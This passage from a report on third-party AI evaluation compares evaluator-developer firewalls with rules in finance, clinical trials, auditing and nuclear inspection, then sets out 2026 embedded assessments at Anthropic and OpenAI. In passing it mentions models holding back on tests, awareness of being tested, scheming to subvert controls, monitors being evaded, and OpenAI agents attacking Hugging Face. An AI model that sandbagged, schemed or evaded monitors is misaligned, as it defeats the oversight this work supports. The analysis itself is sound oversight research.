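| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months, grey-box, with safety records and interviews across the company | Cooling-off periods and several sources of revenue | Secret training runs, or problems in areas nobody sampled |
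| AAL-3, high | Several years, white-box, with the right to examine any decision | Payment from someone other than the developer | Very sophisticated deception, or tampered hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, with hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Several separately chosen teams that share no dependencies | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

They recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI generally and, soon, AAL-2 for the most advanced companies. They very roughly estimate that an evaluation would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels. AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible when they wrote.

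Hurel and colleagues rated how far each kind of access contributes to risks to the developer, such as theft of the model, accidental exposure and misuse of its capabilities. They ran a taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, with support from Google, and based their ratings on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. Sending prompts got a high rating only for helping someone get past the safeguards, while reading the model's internals got high ratings for theft and accidental exposure. Changing the internals was the riskiest kind of access overall, with high ratings for tampering, bypassing safeguards, weaponisation and access that continues after it should have ended.

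Fine-tuning is in this riskiest category, although it was also the most useful technique in Taylor and colleagues' game. Fine-tuning a separate copy of the model in a sealed environment, as Hurel and colleagues recommend, is much safer than altering the model that customers use.

The ratings are indicative and cover only some of what a firewall has to protect. The matrix has no row for conversations with staff, although what people learn in conversation can't be revoked the way a login can. It also has no column for the risk that the developer learns the evaluator's tests, or that the evaluator grows too sympathetic to the developer. Access rules based on the matrix alone would therefore leave the evaluation poorly protected, even though they would protect the developer well.

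### Where the walls belong

With black-box access, the main firewall can sit between the evaluator and the developer. Prompts and answers have to cross it, and the developer has to promise not to log them, but its staff don't need to know who wrote the tasks or how the evaluator scores them. Access to raw reasoning, helpful-only versions and fine-tuning makes this firewall harder to maintain, because someone at the developer has to set it up, but a support contact and a written guide can handle most of that.

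Once an evaluator needs to examine activations, read internal records and interview staff, a firewall between the organisations needs so many exceptions that it no longer protects much. It is better to give a few people access and restrict who they can share their knowledge with. These restrictions can be applied in three places.

A firewall should surround the cleared team, so that only named people at the evaluator see the developer's secrets. Brundage and colleagues compare this to the "clean teams" used in company mergers, whose members see confidential information but stay out of decisions where it could create a conflict of interest. They also suggest dividing an evaluation so that different people examine different parts of the developer. These limits protect the developer from its rivals and let the evaluator's other staff work freely on public research.

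Deep access makes the firewall between advisers and judges more important, because a model's engineers will most want help from the evaluators who know its internals. Judges can read the advisers' notes and question the developer in writing, but they shouldn't have helped fix the model.

A firewall inside the developer should separate the staff who train models from the people who hold the tests. Hurel and colleagues recommend logging and reviewing evaluators' sessions to prevent theft of the model, while evaluators want no logs at all, to protect their tasks. Both requests are reasonable. Brundage and colleagues want test environments in which the developer cannot observe or influence the tests, and sealed hardware might eventually provide them. Until then, the developer's security staff could review the logs, as long as nobody who trains or tunes models can see them. The evaluator should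 know who has access to the logs and get a record of each time someone opens them.

One objection is that walls inside an organisation are weaker than walls between organisations. Colleagues share managers, offices and lunches, and an outsider can't easily check whether a developer's security staff keep quiet. The best protection is to limit what each person knows, because someone who has never seen the test tasks can't give them away. Rehearsal may help too. Taylor and colleagues separated the two teams in their project with information barriers and a referee, and first ran a trial game partly to look for gaps. But each team had only three or four people, and neither stood to lose a product launch.

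A small evaluator that can't keep its advisers apart from its judges could bring in another organisation for one of the jobs, or refuse to advise developers it will later judge. Refusing is cheaper, and probably better for most small evaluators.

### The 200 tasks at three depths

Suppose an evaluator with black-box access runs 200 tasks on the developer's servers, and the developer promises not to log them. The model completes 120, or 60%. The firewall sits between the two organisations, and the evaluator has disclosed nothing except the tasks. But the evaluator doesn't know whether the model could have completed more.

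For a deeper test, the developer supplies a helpful-only version, shows its raw reasoning and allows fine-tuning. The evaluator randomly picks 16 tasks, the most that Taylor and colleagues allowed in their game, and uploads them with correct solutions as training examples. It must treat these 16 as disclosed because the developer's systems hold both the questions and the answers. The other 184 tasks still give a precise score, with the typical chance error rising from 3.5 to 3.6 percentage points.

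If the fine-tuned model completes 156 of the 184, or 85%, the evaluator knows that the model is far more capable than the first test suggested, but not whether it was holding back earlier or improved with training. The developer should then delete the fine-tuned copy, because it has learned from the 16 examples. The firewall can still sit between the organisations, provided the support staff who handle the files don't pass them on.

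The most thorough test uses white-box access and the developer's records. The evaluator can check whether the model's activations show awareness of being tested, suppress that awareness and run the tasks again. It can also search the training data for its own tasks, which is the most direct way to find out whether they leaked. But the search would reveal the tasks to anyone who could see the queries, so it could itself cause contamination.

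At this depth, the evaluator should divide its team. One group holds the 184 tasks and runs the tests and searches where the developer's training staff can't see them. Another reads documents and interviews employees but never sees a task, so its members can talk to engineers without revealing any. A judge receives the scores and the findings from both groups. If the developer wants help with repairs, an adviser can work from the 16 disclosed tasks, writing new examples when those don't show the fault.

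The example also suggests that evaluators should choose the shallowest access that answers their question. Fine-tuning access may be enough to find out how capable a malicious actor could make the model. The evaluator would need the records and activations to judge whether the model is deceptive, or whether the developer has trained it on the test.

### Why some evaluators should stay outside

Some evaluators should work without the access that cleared teams have, even if those teams can do the deepest work. An evaluator that uses only public products has no confidential information for a developer to remove from its report. It also sees what customers and most attackers see.

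Outsiders are also less likely to repeat the insiders' mistakes. If a developer wrongly tells three cleared teams that its model's reasoning is trustworthy, all three may misread the same evidence. Brundage and colleagues ask for teams with no shared dependencies only at their highest level of assurance, but an outsider can provide some of that independence now, at much lower cost.

Black-box tools did best in AuditBench, which gives some reason to think outsiders can be effective. Developers could help by giving qualified outsiders more control over prompt format, which wouldn't require discussing any particular test. Every additional account carries some security risk because thieves can steal a login, but Hurel and colleagues rate prompt access among the least dangerous kinds of access.

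Outsiders will still miss some things, such as a model that misbehaves only inside the company, and their failure to find a problem is weak evidence that the model is safe.

Giving an evaluator deep access is much easier than undoing its effects. The evaluator's staff can return their laptops at the end of an assessment, but they will still remember the developer's methods and the people they worked with. An evaluator that wants to remain an outsider may therefore have to turn down deep access.

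## How do other professions regulate contact?

Stock analysts, clinical trial monitors, financial auditors and government inspectors all judge organisations whose cooperation they need. Each profession allows some contact and bans the kind it considers most dangerous, and all four have had failures that revealed gaps in their rules.

### Securities research: talking with a chaperone

A large investment bank employs analysts, who publish recommendations to buy, hold or sell shares, and investment bankers, who earn fees by helping companies issue those shares. According to GAO's *Securities Research* (2012), a review by the US Congress's audit agency, regulators said they had found around 2000 that bankers' evaluations of analysts affected the analysts' pay, and that bankers implicitly promised potential clients favourable research. Twelve firms settled with the regulators in 2003 and 2004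 for a total of more than $1.4 billion.

The settlement built a firewall between two departments of the same company. SEC's *Addendum A*, the terms that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) agreed with one of the firms, banned all communication between analysts and bankers except in listed cases:

- Bankers could ask for analysts' views on a proposed deal or on industry trends, but only through the managers of the research department or with the firm's legal or compliance staff present.
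- Analysts could raise industry trends with bankers under the same conditions. Nobody could use these conversations to find new deals.
- A committee deciding whether to take on a deal could question an analyst in front of the bankers, but it also had to let the analyst speak without them.
- Analysts and bankers could talk freely about anything unrelated to research or banking.

The firm had to log any briefing an analyst gave to ten or more salespeople or investors about a deal, but the firewall clause did not require a log of the chaperoned conversations. Bankers also lost their say in what analysts were paid and which companies they covered, and a significant part of a lead analyst's pay had to reflect the quality and accuracy of the work.

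Of the ten studies GAO reviewed, six looked at whether recommendations became less optimistic, and five of those found that they did. In one, the ratio of "buy" to "sell" recommendations fell from a peak of 35 to 1 in mid-2000 to 3 to 1 in June 2003. But the first ten firms settled only in April 2003, so the settlement can't have caused most of that decline.

*Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (Kadan, Madureira and colleagues, 2009) found that after the reforms, analysts whose firms did business with a company were no longer more likely than others to rate it optimistically, but were still reluctant to rate it pessimistically. Recommendations became less informative overall. Optimistic ones became rarer and more informative, while neutral and pessimistic ones became more common and less informative.

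The study can't establish that the firewall caused this loss of information. Many firms replaced a five-grade rating scale with a three-grade one in the same period, and a coarser scale conveys less. New industry-wide rules also took effect within a year or so of the settlement. The other studies in GAO's review disagreed about informativeness. The evidence that the whole package of reforms reduced bias is fairly good, but nobody has measured how much the chaperones contributed.

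Some favouritism may also have moved to the "top pick" label, which analysts used extensively for their best ideas after the settlement. *Who Benefits from Analyst "Top Picks"?* found that top picks were more likely than other recommended companies to be clients of the analyst's bank, yet they had greater investment value than ordinary "buy" recommendations.

The firewall had gaps too. One firm admitted that its system failed to block electronic messages between the departments for nearly nine months. An investor group pointed out to GAO that analysts and bankers could talk outside the office. Analysts' pay could still depend on the whole firm's profits, including those from investment banking.

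### Replacing the chaperone rule

In 2009 the firms, with the SEC's agreement, asked a court to relax most of the terms. In March 2010 the court approved every change except one, which would have let analysts and bankers discuss market trends without a chaperone.

The chaperone requirement has ended. The SEC's *Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025) announced that the agency had agreed to end the remaining terms, partly because a newer rule covers the same conflicts. FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, adopted that rule, *2241. Research Analysts and Research Reports*, in 2015. It requires barriers that insulate analysts from bankers' pressure, bans bankers from reviewing drafts or influencing analysts' pay, and bans retaliation for unfavourable research. It lets each firm decide when a conversation needs a chaperone.

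The banks had complained that the old rule blocked harmless contact. According to Ropes & Gray's *SEC Agrees to Ease Long-Standing Research Analyst Restrictions on Major Banks* (2025), a banker could not ask an analyst for the dial-in details of a public call, or listen silently while an analyst questioned a company's managers. In *Statement On The Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025), SEC commissioner Uyeda linked the restrictions to a fall in research on smaller companies. The decline is weak evidence against the firewall, because many other things changed in the same two decades.

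Arthur Levitt, a former SEC chairman, objected that analysts might become corrupt again without the settlement. In *Time to Move On*, FINRA's chief executive, Robert Cook, replied that the chaperones had not stopped analysts at several of the settling firms from improperly soliciting business from a company that was planning to sell shares in 2014. FINRA punished those firms, along with one outside the settlement, under its own rules. Cook was defending his own organisation's rule, but his example shows that a chaperone requirement is not enough by itself, though it can't show how many improper conversations the requirement prevented.

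Rule 2241 also has a procedure that AI evaluators could copy almost unchanged. An analyst may send parts of a draft to the company it describes for fact-checking, but not the summary, the rating or the price target. Compliance staff must receive the full draft first. If the analyst then wants to change the rating, compliance staff must approve the reasons in writing, and the firm keeps the drafts for three years. An outsider with access to those records could see whether the company had changed the analyst's mind.

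### Clinical trials: open and closed sessions

A large drug trial often has a data monitoring committee, a small group of doctors and statisticians who check the results while the trial is running to see if one group of patients is doing much worse. The sponsor, usually the company that makes the drug, should not know these early results, because it might change the trial to suit them. Doctors who heard a rumour about the results might also stop enrolling patients.

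In 2006, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued guidance that describes two-part meetings for the committee monitoring a clinical trial's data. The sponsor's staff and the trial's lead investigators can attend the open session, which covers recruitment, missing data and other matters that don't reveal how the treatments compare. They leave before the closed session, which is limited to the committee and a statistician who holds the unblinded data, meaning results that identify which patients received which treatment. The FDA prefers this statistician to be independent of the sponsor.

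The committee keeps separate minutes of the closed session, and the sponsor does not see them until the trial ends. The sponsor usually pays the committee, but it receives only a recommendation to continue, change or stop the trial, with as little explanation as possible and without the underlying data.

A trial of the weight-loss drug Contrave shows the damage a leak can do. The FDA needed early results to decide whether to approve the drug, so a limited group at its maker, Orexigen, was allowed to see them. In March 2015 the company published them in a patent filing. These results, based on a quarter of the planned number of heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths, appeared to show that the drug cut the risk by 41%. By the halfway point the apparent reduction was only 12%, which could easily have been chance. Nissen and colleagues reported in *JAMA* in 2016 that the trial's academic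 leaders had recommended stopping it because the disclosure had compromised it. The trial never settled whether the drug was safe for the heart.

Committees also need a way to object when a sponsor misreports their work. In March 2021 AstraZeneca announced that its COVID-19 vaccine had been 79% effective in a US trial. The monitoring committee told the company and US health agencies that the figure might rest on outdated data, and one of the agencies made the concern public. AstraZeneca published a revised figure of 76% two days later. The US government had set up this committee, which probably made it easier for its members to take their concern outside the company.

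An AI evaluator could divide its meetings in the same way. The developer's engineers would attend to discuss how to run the model and any server problems, then leave before anyone mentioned a secret task. One named person would hold the results.

### Financial audit: full access and limits on other business

Auditors have much more contact with the companies they judge. They work in a client's offices, question its staff and read its contracts, usually without a chaperone.

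Arthur Andersen had all this access at the energy company Enron, along with permanent office space in Enron's headquarters. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. When Carl Bass, one of Andersen's own accounting specialists, objected to some of Enron's methods, Enron complained and Andersen removed him from Enron matters. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after admitting that it had overstated its profits for years.

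Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act the following year. It left auditors' access alone and restricted their other ties to clients:

- An auditor may not also keep the client's books, design its financial systems or provide various other services. Independent directors must approve most of the services that remain legal.
- Those directors, not the managers, hire the auditor and set its fee.
- The partner who leads the audit must hand over after five years.
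- A firm can't audit a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on that company's audit for the firm within the previous year.
- Managers may not mislead or coerce the auditor, and the auditor must keep its working papers for seven years.

The Act also created a regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, to inspect the auditors. In 2023 it found serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits it inspected. It deliberately picks risky audits, and a deficiency means the auditor gathered too little evidence, not that the accounts were wrong. Still, independence rules don't guarantee careful work.

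Researchers also disagreed about whether selling other services had biased auditors before the ban. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) found more signs of manipulated earnings at companies that bought a larger share of other services from their auditor. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) found that auditors were no less willing to warn that such clients might fail. The ban removed an obvious motive for leniency, but its benefits are uncertain.

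The failure most relevant to AI evaluators is the leak of confidential inspection plans to the audit firm KPMG. From 2015, KPMG hired people from the audit oversight board who brought lists of the KPMG audits the board planned to inspect, and a board employee later leaked more. KPMG staff went back over the listed audits before the inspectors arrived. In 2019 the SEC fined the firm $50 million for this and for cheating in training exams. The board's inspection standards are public, but its choice of audits must stay secret, like a held-out test for an AI model.

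### Resident supervision: years on site

Some government inspectors spend years inside the organisations they judge. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites nuclear power and banking, among other industries, as precedents for placing evaluators inside AI developers.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations inspectors at every operating nuclear plant. Its rules require the plant to give them free office space and the same immediate access as regular employees. Inspectors may speak to workers in private, and plant staff may not warn each other that an inspector has arrived. An inspector can normally stay at one plant for no more than seven years. The NRC publishes most of its inspection reports.

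Bank examiners work at the largest US banks on similar terms. They may examine all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath, but their reports and ratings are confidential. One of the main agencies normally replaces its lead examiner at a large bank after five years. Senior examiners must wait a year before taking a job at a bank they supervised.

The best-known evidence of capture, in which supervisors come to serve the interests of the firms they supervise, comes from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. After the financial crisis, its president asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why it had missed the dangers. Beim's 2009 report described staff who deferred to the banks. One person told him that capture had set in within three weeks of starting the job, which is too soon for a five-year limit to prevent. Beim also found that employees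 were afraid to contradict their own superiors, a problem that a firewall between staff and the banks would not have fixed.

The New York Fed assigned Carmen Segarra to Goldman Sachs in 2011 and dismissed her the next year. She said she lost her job for refusing to soften a finding about Goldman, which the New York Fed denied. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, and the recordings became public in 2014. Without them, outsiders would have had only the two sides' accounts.

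Beim's interviews are good evidence of deference, but he did not compare resident examiners with examiners who only visited. Two studies suggest that contact was not the main problem. Kandrac and Schlusche (2021) found that savings institutions in one part of the US took more risks and failed more often after a regulator moved its office in 1983, lost many of its staff and carried out far fewer examinations. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014) found that when state and federal examiners took turns inspecting the same banks, the federal examiners downgraded them almost twice as often. Both kinds of examiner had access to the same banks, so the difference probably had more to do with their employers.

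Inspectors can also miss things because they don't recognise a danger. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor, leaving only a thin steel lining. The NRC had inspectors on site throughout. GAO concluded in 2004 that their inspections produced inaccurate and incomplete information, partly because the NRC underestimated this kind of corrosion.

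### The four arrangements by channel

| Channel | Securities research | Clinical trials | Financial audit | Resident supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money and selection | The bank employs the analyst, but bankers have no say in pay | The sponsor usually picks and pays the committee | The client pays, and its independent directors choose | The government chooses and pays, often out of fees from the industry |
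| Test content and findings | The company may check facts but can't see the rating | The sponsor gets a recommendation without the comparative results | The client knows the standards and hears about problems | The firm receives the findings and must respond |
| Internal information | Analysts get deal information only under supervision | The committee and its statistician see everything | The auditor sees whatever it needs | Inspectors see whatever they need |
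| Conversations and staff | A chaperone under the settlement, firm-by-firm barriers since | The sponsor attends open sessions only | Free conversation, with partner rotation and a one-year wait for some jobs | Free conversation, with limits on tenure and, for banks, a one-year wait |
| Publication | The analyst publishes | The sponsor publishes, and closed minutes stay secret until the end | The auditor publishes a short opinion | Most nuclear reports are public, and bank ratings are secret |

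The professions that need the most information put few limits on conversation and many on money, jobs and selection. The Gujarat experiment also changed auditors' incentives but left their visits in place. Clinical trials have the strictest rules on conversation, because sharing information can itself damage the trial.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Most of these arrangements rely on legal powers that AI evaluators lack. A nuclear plant that shuts out its inspectors can lose its licence, and a US company can't stay on a stock exchange without an audit. The law has only begun to give AI evaluators anything similar, so a developer that dislikes a question can usually refuse to answer it. This lack of legal power also changes the effect of safeguards borrowed from other industries, such as the escorts, on-site reading rooms and temporary accounts that Charnock and colleagues list as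 options for AI developers. These are sensible precautions against theft, but an escort who works for the developer also learns what the evaluator is looking at, which the NRC's ban on warnings is meant to prevent.

The older professions also have settled standards. An auditor compares accounts with published rules, and a clinical trial's monitoring committee often has a stopping threshold that statisticians set before the trial began. AI evaluators often have to invent the measure as well as apply it. A developer's engineer may persuade an evaluator that a failed task was unfair, and may be right. A compliance lawyer acting as chaperone can recognise when a banker is asking for a better rating, but would have little idea whether the engineer's argument was sound. A chaperone for AI evaluations would therefore need technical training, or the evaluator would have to record the discussion for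 a second expert to check.

Rotation requires a supply of replacements. A large audit firm has thousands of partners and can rotate one off a client every five years. An AI evaluator may have only two or three people who understand a developer's monitoring system, and their replacements would have to learn it from scratch. The evaluator could more easily bring in one outsider to review each major judgment.

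The time limits don't fit either. Five years covers several generations of AI models, and Beim's interviewee thought three weeks was enough for capture to begin. An evaluator could instead review its staff's assignments after each major model release. Detailed rules are also likely to go out of date quickly. The research settlement allowed the firms to seek changes after five years, but parts of it lasted 22. A looser rule like FINRA's adapts better, but it depends on a regulator that inspects firms. From 2005 to 2010, FINRA and its predecessors carried out 791 examinations covering the analyst rules and found deficiencies, mostly minor, in 39% of them. No comparable body checks AI evaluators' firewalls.

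AI tests lose value when developers see them. A nuclear inspector can explain exactly how a valve will be checked and the check still works, but an AI evaluator that explains a test task in the same detail has to replace it. Clinical trials come closest to this problem, but they need secrecy only until the trial ends, while an AI evaluator may want to use the same tasks on the next model. The sponsor of a trial also isn't trying to repair the drug while the trial runs, whereas an AI developer wants to know right away what went wrong.

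Job changes are a particular risk for the same reason, as KPMG's hiring showed. If a developer recruits the person who wrote the 200 tasks, a one-year cooling-off period like the one for senior bank examiners protects the test only if the evaluator replaces the tasks within that year.

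## What contact do the embedded assessments of 2026 allow?

Embedded evaluators work inside a developer much as resident examiners work inside a bank, but they need the developer's invitation and must negotiate what they may see and whom they may talk to. Between March and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI settled on quite different terms.

### Short visits, March to August

METR tested Anthropic's internal monitoring for three weeks in March. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September paper by Charnock and colleagues, calls this the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems.

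METR then worked inside OpenAI twice during the summer, both times with Redwood Research. For a review of OpenAI's monitoring between 21 July and 11 August, each nonprofit sent one researcher. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They had escorts on site, and their OpenAI-issued devices never left the premises. METR and Redwood published the review on 22 October.

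The other visit followed the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood investigated what the agents had done. According to Mother Jones, they initially had two days on site, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days, or at most 18 working days among the three of them. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, later wrote that the output of the agents they used was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

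The Hugging Face investigators got more from talking to OpenAI than they could have from files alone. Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators asked how OpenAI had assembled its datasets, and requested a fuller set of transcripts when the first proved limited. But they couldn't query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, so working inside a developer's office doesn't guarantee an evaluator the access it needs.

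### Why bring evaluators into the building?

Security is part of the case for embedding. A remote evaluator usually needs login credentials that work over the internet, and anyone who steals them may be able to copy the model or remove its safeguards. On site, the developer can provide its own computers, keep them in a locked room and limit what leaves the building. Charnock and colleagues therefore think a developer can safely show more to an embedded evaluator than to a remote one.

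Some risks are also hard to study from outside. Whether an AI agent could sabotage a developer's work depends on the tasks and permissions the developer gives it and on who reads the monitors' warnings. A developer could build a copy of its systems for a remote evaluator, but the evaluator would struggle to check that the copy was accurate, and it would soon be out of date as the real systems changed. Evaluators on site can compare what staff tell them with what they see for themselves.

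However, embedding makes conversations harder to control. Evaluators may overhear things outside the scope of their review. Charnock and colleagues note that employees may tell evaluators more in informal conversation than in a documented interview, including concerns they haven't raised with their managers. Developers see this as a leak, but it may be the most useful part of an evaluator's visit. Most of the disagreement over the autumn agreements is about how to treat such conversations.

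### The September pledges

On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving a team of evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would check that Anthropic follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of its training processes as well as its finished models. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar pledge the same day.

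"Employee-like" is vague, because a company's employees don't all see the same things. Charnock and colleagues offer a more exact standard, access parity, under which evaluators should have the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers. If such an employee can open a file without asking anyone, the evaluator should be able to as well.

Turning the pledges into contracts took about a month at Anthropic and two at OpenAI. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, says both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared findings would reveal trade secrets. One person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open. On 14 October, METR publicly proposed that developers allow private interviews with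 staff and timely publication, and be open about any limits on access.

### Anthropic's terms for METR

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR the next day. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close the gap between what evaluators and developers understand about the developers' systems. Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams have.

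Any Anthropic employee may talk to the METR team. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes the company as saying that its staff can share information with the team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages staff to do so. Staff may not share customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of Anthropic's models.

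The first two exclusions would probably not hinder an alignment assessment much, but the third, the model's architecture, could matter more. Evaluators often rely on a model's written reasoning to tell whether it is scheming, and a model with a new architecture might do more of its reasoning in a form nobody can read. According to Clubic, Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, but says it will generally try to share it, after internal approval, when the stakes justify doing so. METR therefore depends on Anthropic to recognise when the architecture is relevant to a risk.

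METR is so far the only evaluator at the highest of three levels of access:

- At the first level, an evaluator carries out a narrow investigation with whatever access Anthropic grants.
- At the second, it receives more information and has more freedom to publish.
- At the third, it also gets employee-like access.

New partners get less access until they show that they can keep secrets and have the necessary skills and resources. SecureBio is at the first level and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

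Trusting evaluators gradually makes sense, but Anthropic decides who moves up, so an evaluator at the first level has another reason to stay agreeable.

### METR's internal firewall

The six people at Anthropic are separated from much of their own organisation. Clubic reports that even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects have no access to the embedded team's work. Binding agreements also restrict what the team may pass on.

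This fits METR's (2026) general confidentiality policy, whose strictest level is "internally siloed". Dividing staff this way also reduces the damage a disloyal employee could do, because fewer people know each secret.

The firewall matters more because METR also works with OpenAI. Without the firewall, neither company would have much reason to give access to its systems to an evaluator that also has access to its rival's.

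This protection can keep useful knowledge from METR's other researchers. Suppose one of them is testing an unreleased Claude model from METR's own office and gets a surprisingly low score. A member of the embedded team might know that the model has a fault in how it uses tools, but couldn't mention it. METR could then publish a result that some of its own staff know is misleading. The embedded team could ask Anthropic for permission to correct the error, but Anthropic would learn something about METR's unfinished work from the request.

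The firewall does less to protect METR's independence, because keeping documents from colleagues doesn't affect relationships that existed before the assessment began. Clubic reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, and other critics consider METR too close to Anthropic because both have ties to the same AI safety movement.

### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and the nonprofit research lab Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the agreements as a pilot. Each evaluator has its own task and access.

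Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. This includes looking for signs that training rewards such behaviour, that tests can provoke it or that it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and asking whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo has already helped OpenAI stress-test the training meant to prevent scheming, so it will be judging work that it helped to examine.

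In an alignment assessment, METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding good results. According to OpenAI's description, quoted by Zvi, METR can query saved versions of the model, read transcripts from training and testing, and see the monitors' records. METR sets its own priorities within that run. The two also have a preliminary agreement for another assessment of OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI concedes in a footnote that the alignment assessment is narrower than METR had proposed in October. Ideally, METR wanted the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

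Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of any of the four agreements. Transluce will review some of the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task properly. Its staff will have six weeks on site, starting in early December. They can use some of their own tools and tests, and can ask for further access, which OpenAI may refuse. Transluce will publish what access it asked for and what it got. It says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

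Goodfire, the adviser among the four, will help OpenAI monitor and repair training runs. The table omits Goodfire because its agreement promises "deep access" without much detail. "None reported" means that the announcements and press accounts cited here mention no such term.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team size | Six | Six | None reported | None reported |
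| Duration | Ongoing | Four months | None reported; the first phase covers one training run | Six weeks |
| Open | Internal systems roughly on par with those of Anthropic's risk teams | Selected models, training data and records, monitoring systems | Saved versions, transcripts and monitoring records from the run | A handful of models with raw reasoning, selected tests, transcripts, safety documents |
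| Closed | Customer data, legally privileged information, architecture | Whatever OpenAI withholds as infeasible, insecure or proprietary | Other training runs, in the first phase | Whatever OpenAI declines to add |
| Approval of individual evaluators | None reported | Unclear | Unclear | OpenAI approves each person |
| Contact with staff | Employees may share information as with a colleague | A list of approved employees; others only once OpenAI is involved | Unclear | Approved researchers only |
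| Internal messaging | None reported | No access | No access | No access |
| Cooling-off | None reported | Part of OpenAI's protocols | Part of OpenAI's protocols | Part of OpenAI's protocols |

OpenAI's power to approve individual evaluators is easiest to defend as a security check. Transluce says OpenAI can screen Transluce's staff for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A developer has good reason to vet outsiders before showing them an unreleased model. But the same power would let OpenAI keep out a researcher who had criticised it in public. OpenAI could reduce suspicion that it was doing this by giving its reasons for each rejection and letting the evaluating organisation publish the number of rejections.

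Cooling-off periods address the risk from what evaluators remember after they leave. Charnock and colleagues suggest a waiting period before an embedded evaluator may join one of the developer's competitors. They argue that, with strict enough rules, an evaluator could pose less risk to trade secrets than the developer's own engineers, who may be free to move straight to a rival. If OpenAI's cooling-off rules work this way, they weaken the case for restricting whom evaluators may talk to in the meantime.

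### Closing subjects or closing people

To protect secrets, Anthropic mainly restricts which subjects embedded evaluators can discuss, while OpenAI mainly restricts whom they can talk to. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report, describes OpenAI's rule for Apollo. Apollo's evaluators can talk to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI says evaluators can ask to speak to other people.

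Suppose an engineer who isn't on the list knows that one of OpenAI's monitors was switched off for a week during training, and she approaches an Apollo evaluator. The evaluator has to stop her before she gets into detail and report the approach to OpenAI, which then knows she wants to talk and can probably guess why. She may well decide to say nothing. An engineer with the same knowledge at Anthropic could tell the METR team, because the monitor's history isn't customer data, legal advice or architecture.

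OpenAI's rule is easier to enforce. OpenAI can brief the listed employees on what not to reveal, and it knows whom to ask if a secret leaks. Anthropic has to trust all its employees to recognise a closed subject when one comes up, and some will fail to. An engineer explaining why a monitor misses certain behaviour might describe part of the model's design without thinking.

But OpenAI's rule is poorly matched to the trade secrets it is meant to protect, since a listed engineer may know plenty of them and an unlisted one may know only about the monitor. The rule also works only if OpenAI can tell in advance who has something useful to say. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that interviews help evaluators find their blind spots. An evaluator can't ask OpenAI to add someone to the list without knowing that the person, or the problem, exists.

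A list can also bias an assessment unintentionally. A manager asked to nominate people who understand the monitors will naturally choose the team that built them. That team will know the most about how the monitors should work, but the engineers who find ways around them every day, or who argued for a different design, may know more about how they fail.

Chaperones at investment banks were there to protect the analyst from pressure, while OpenAI's rule includes the company being judged in the conversation. The closer precedent is the nuclear inspector, who may speak to workers in private. METR asked developers for private interviews in October, but NDTV does not report that Anthropic agreed. Anthropic's employees may speak to METR as they would to a colleague, but that alone doesn't guarantee that their managers won't find out.

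OpenAI could keep its list for scheduled technical interviews and add a private channel for anyone with a safety concern. A rule against discussing architecture or customer data could apply to that channel too. If an evaluator heard a secret there, the agreement's confidentiality terms would still apply.

### Turning a remark into evidence

Apollo also needs independent proof or an attestation from OpenAI before it can publish what an employee tells it. The rule is sound because a remark over lunch may be out of date, or the evaluator may have misunderstood it. If OpenAI attests to the remark, readers also know that the company, rather than the employee, stands behind it.

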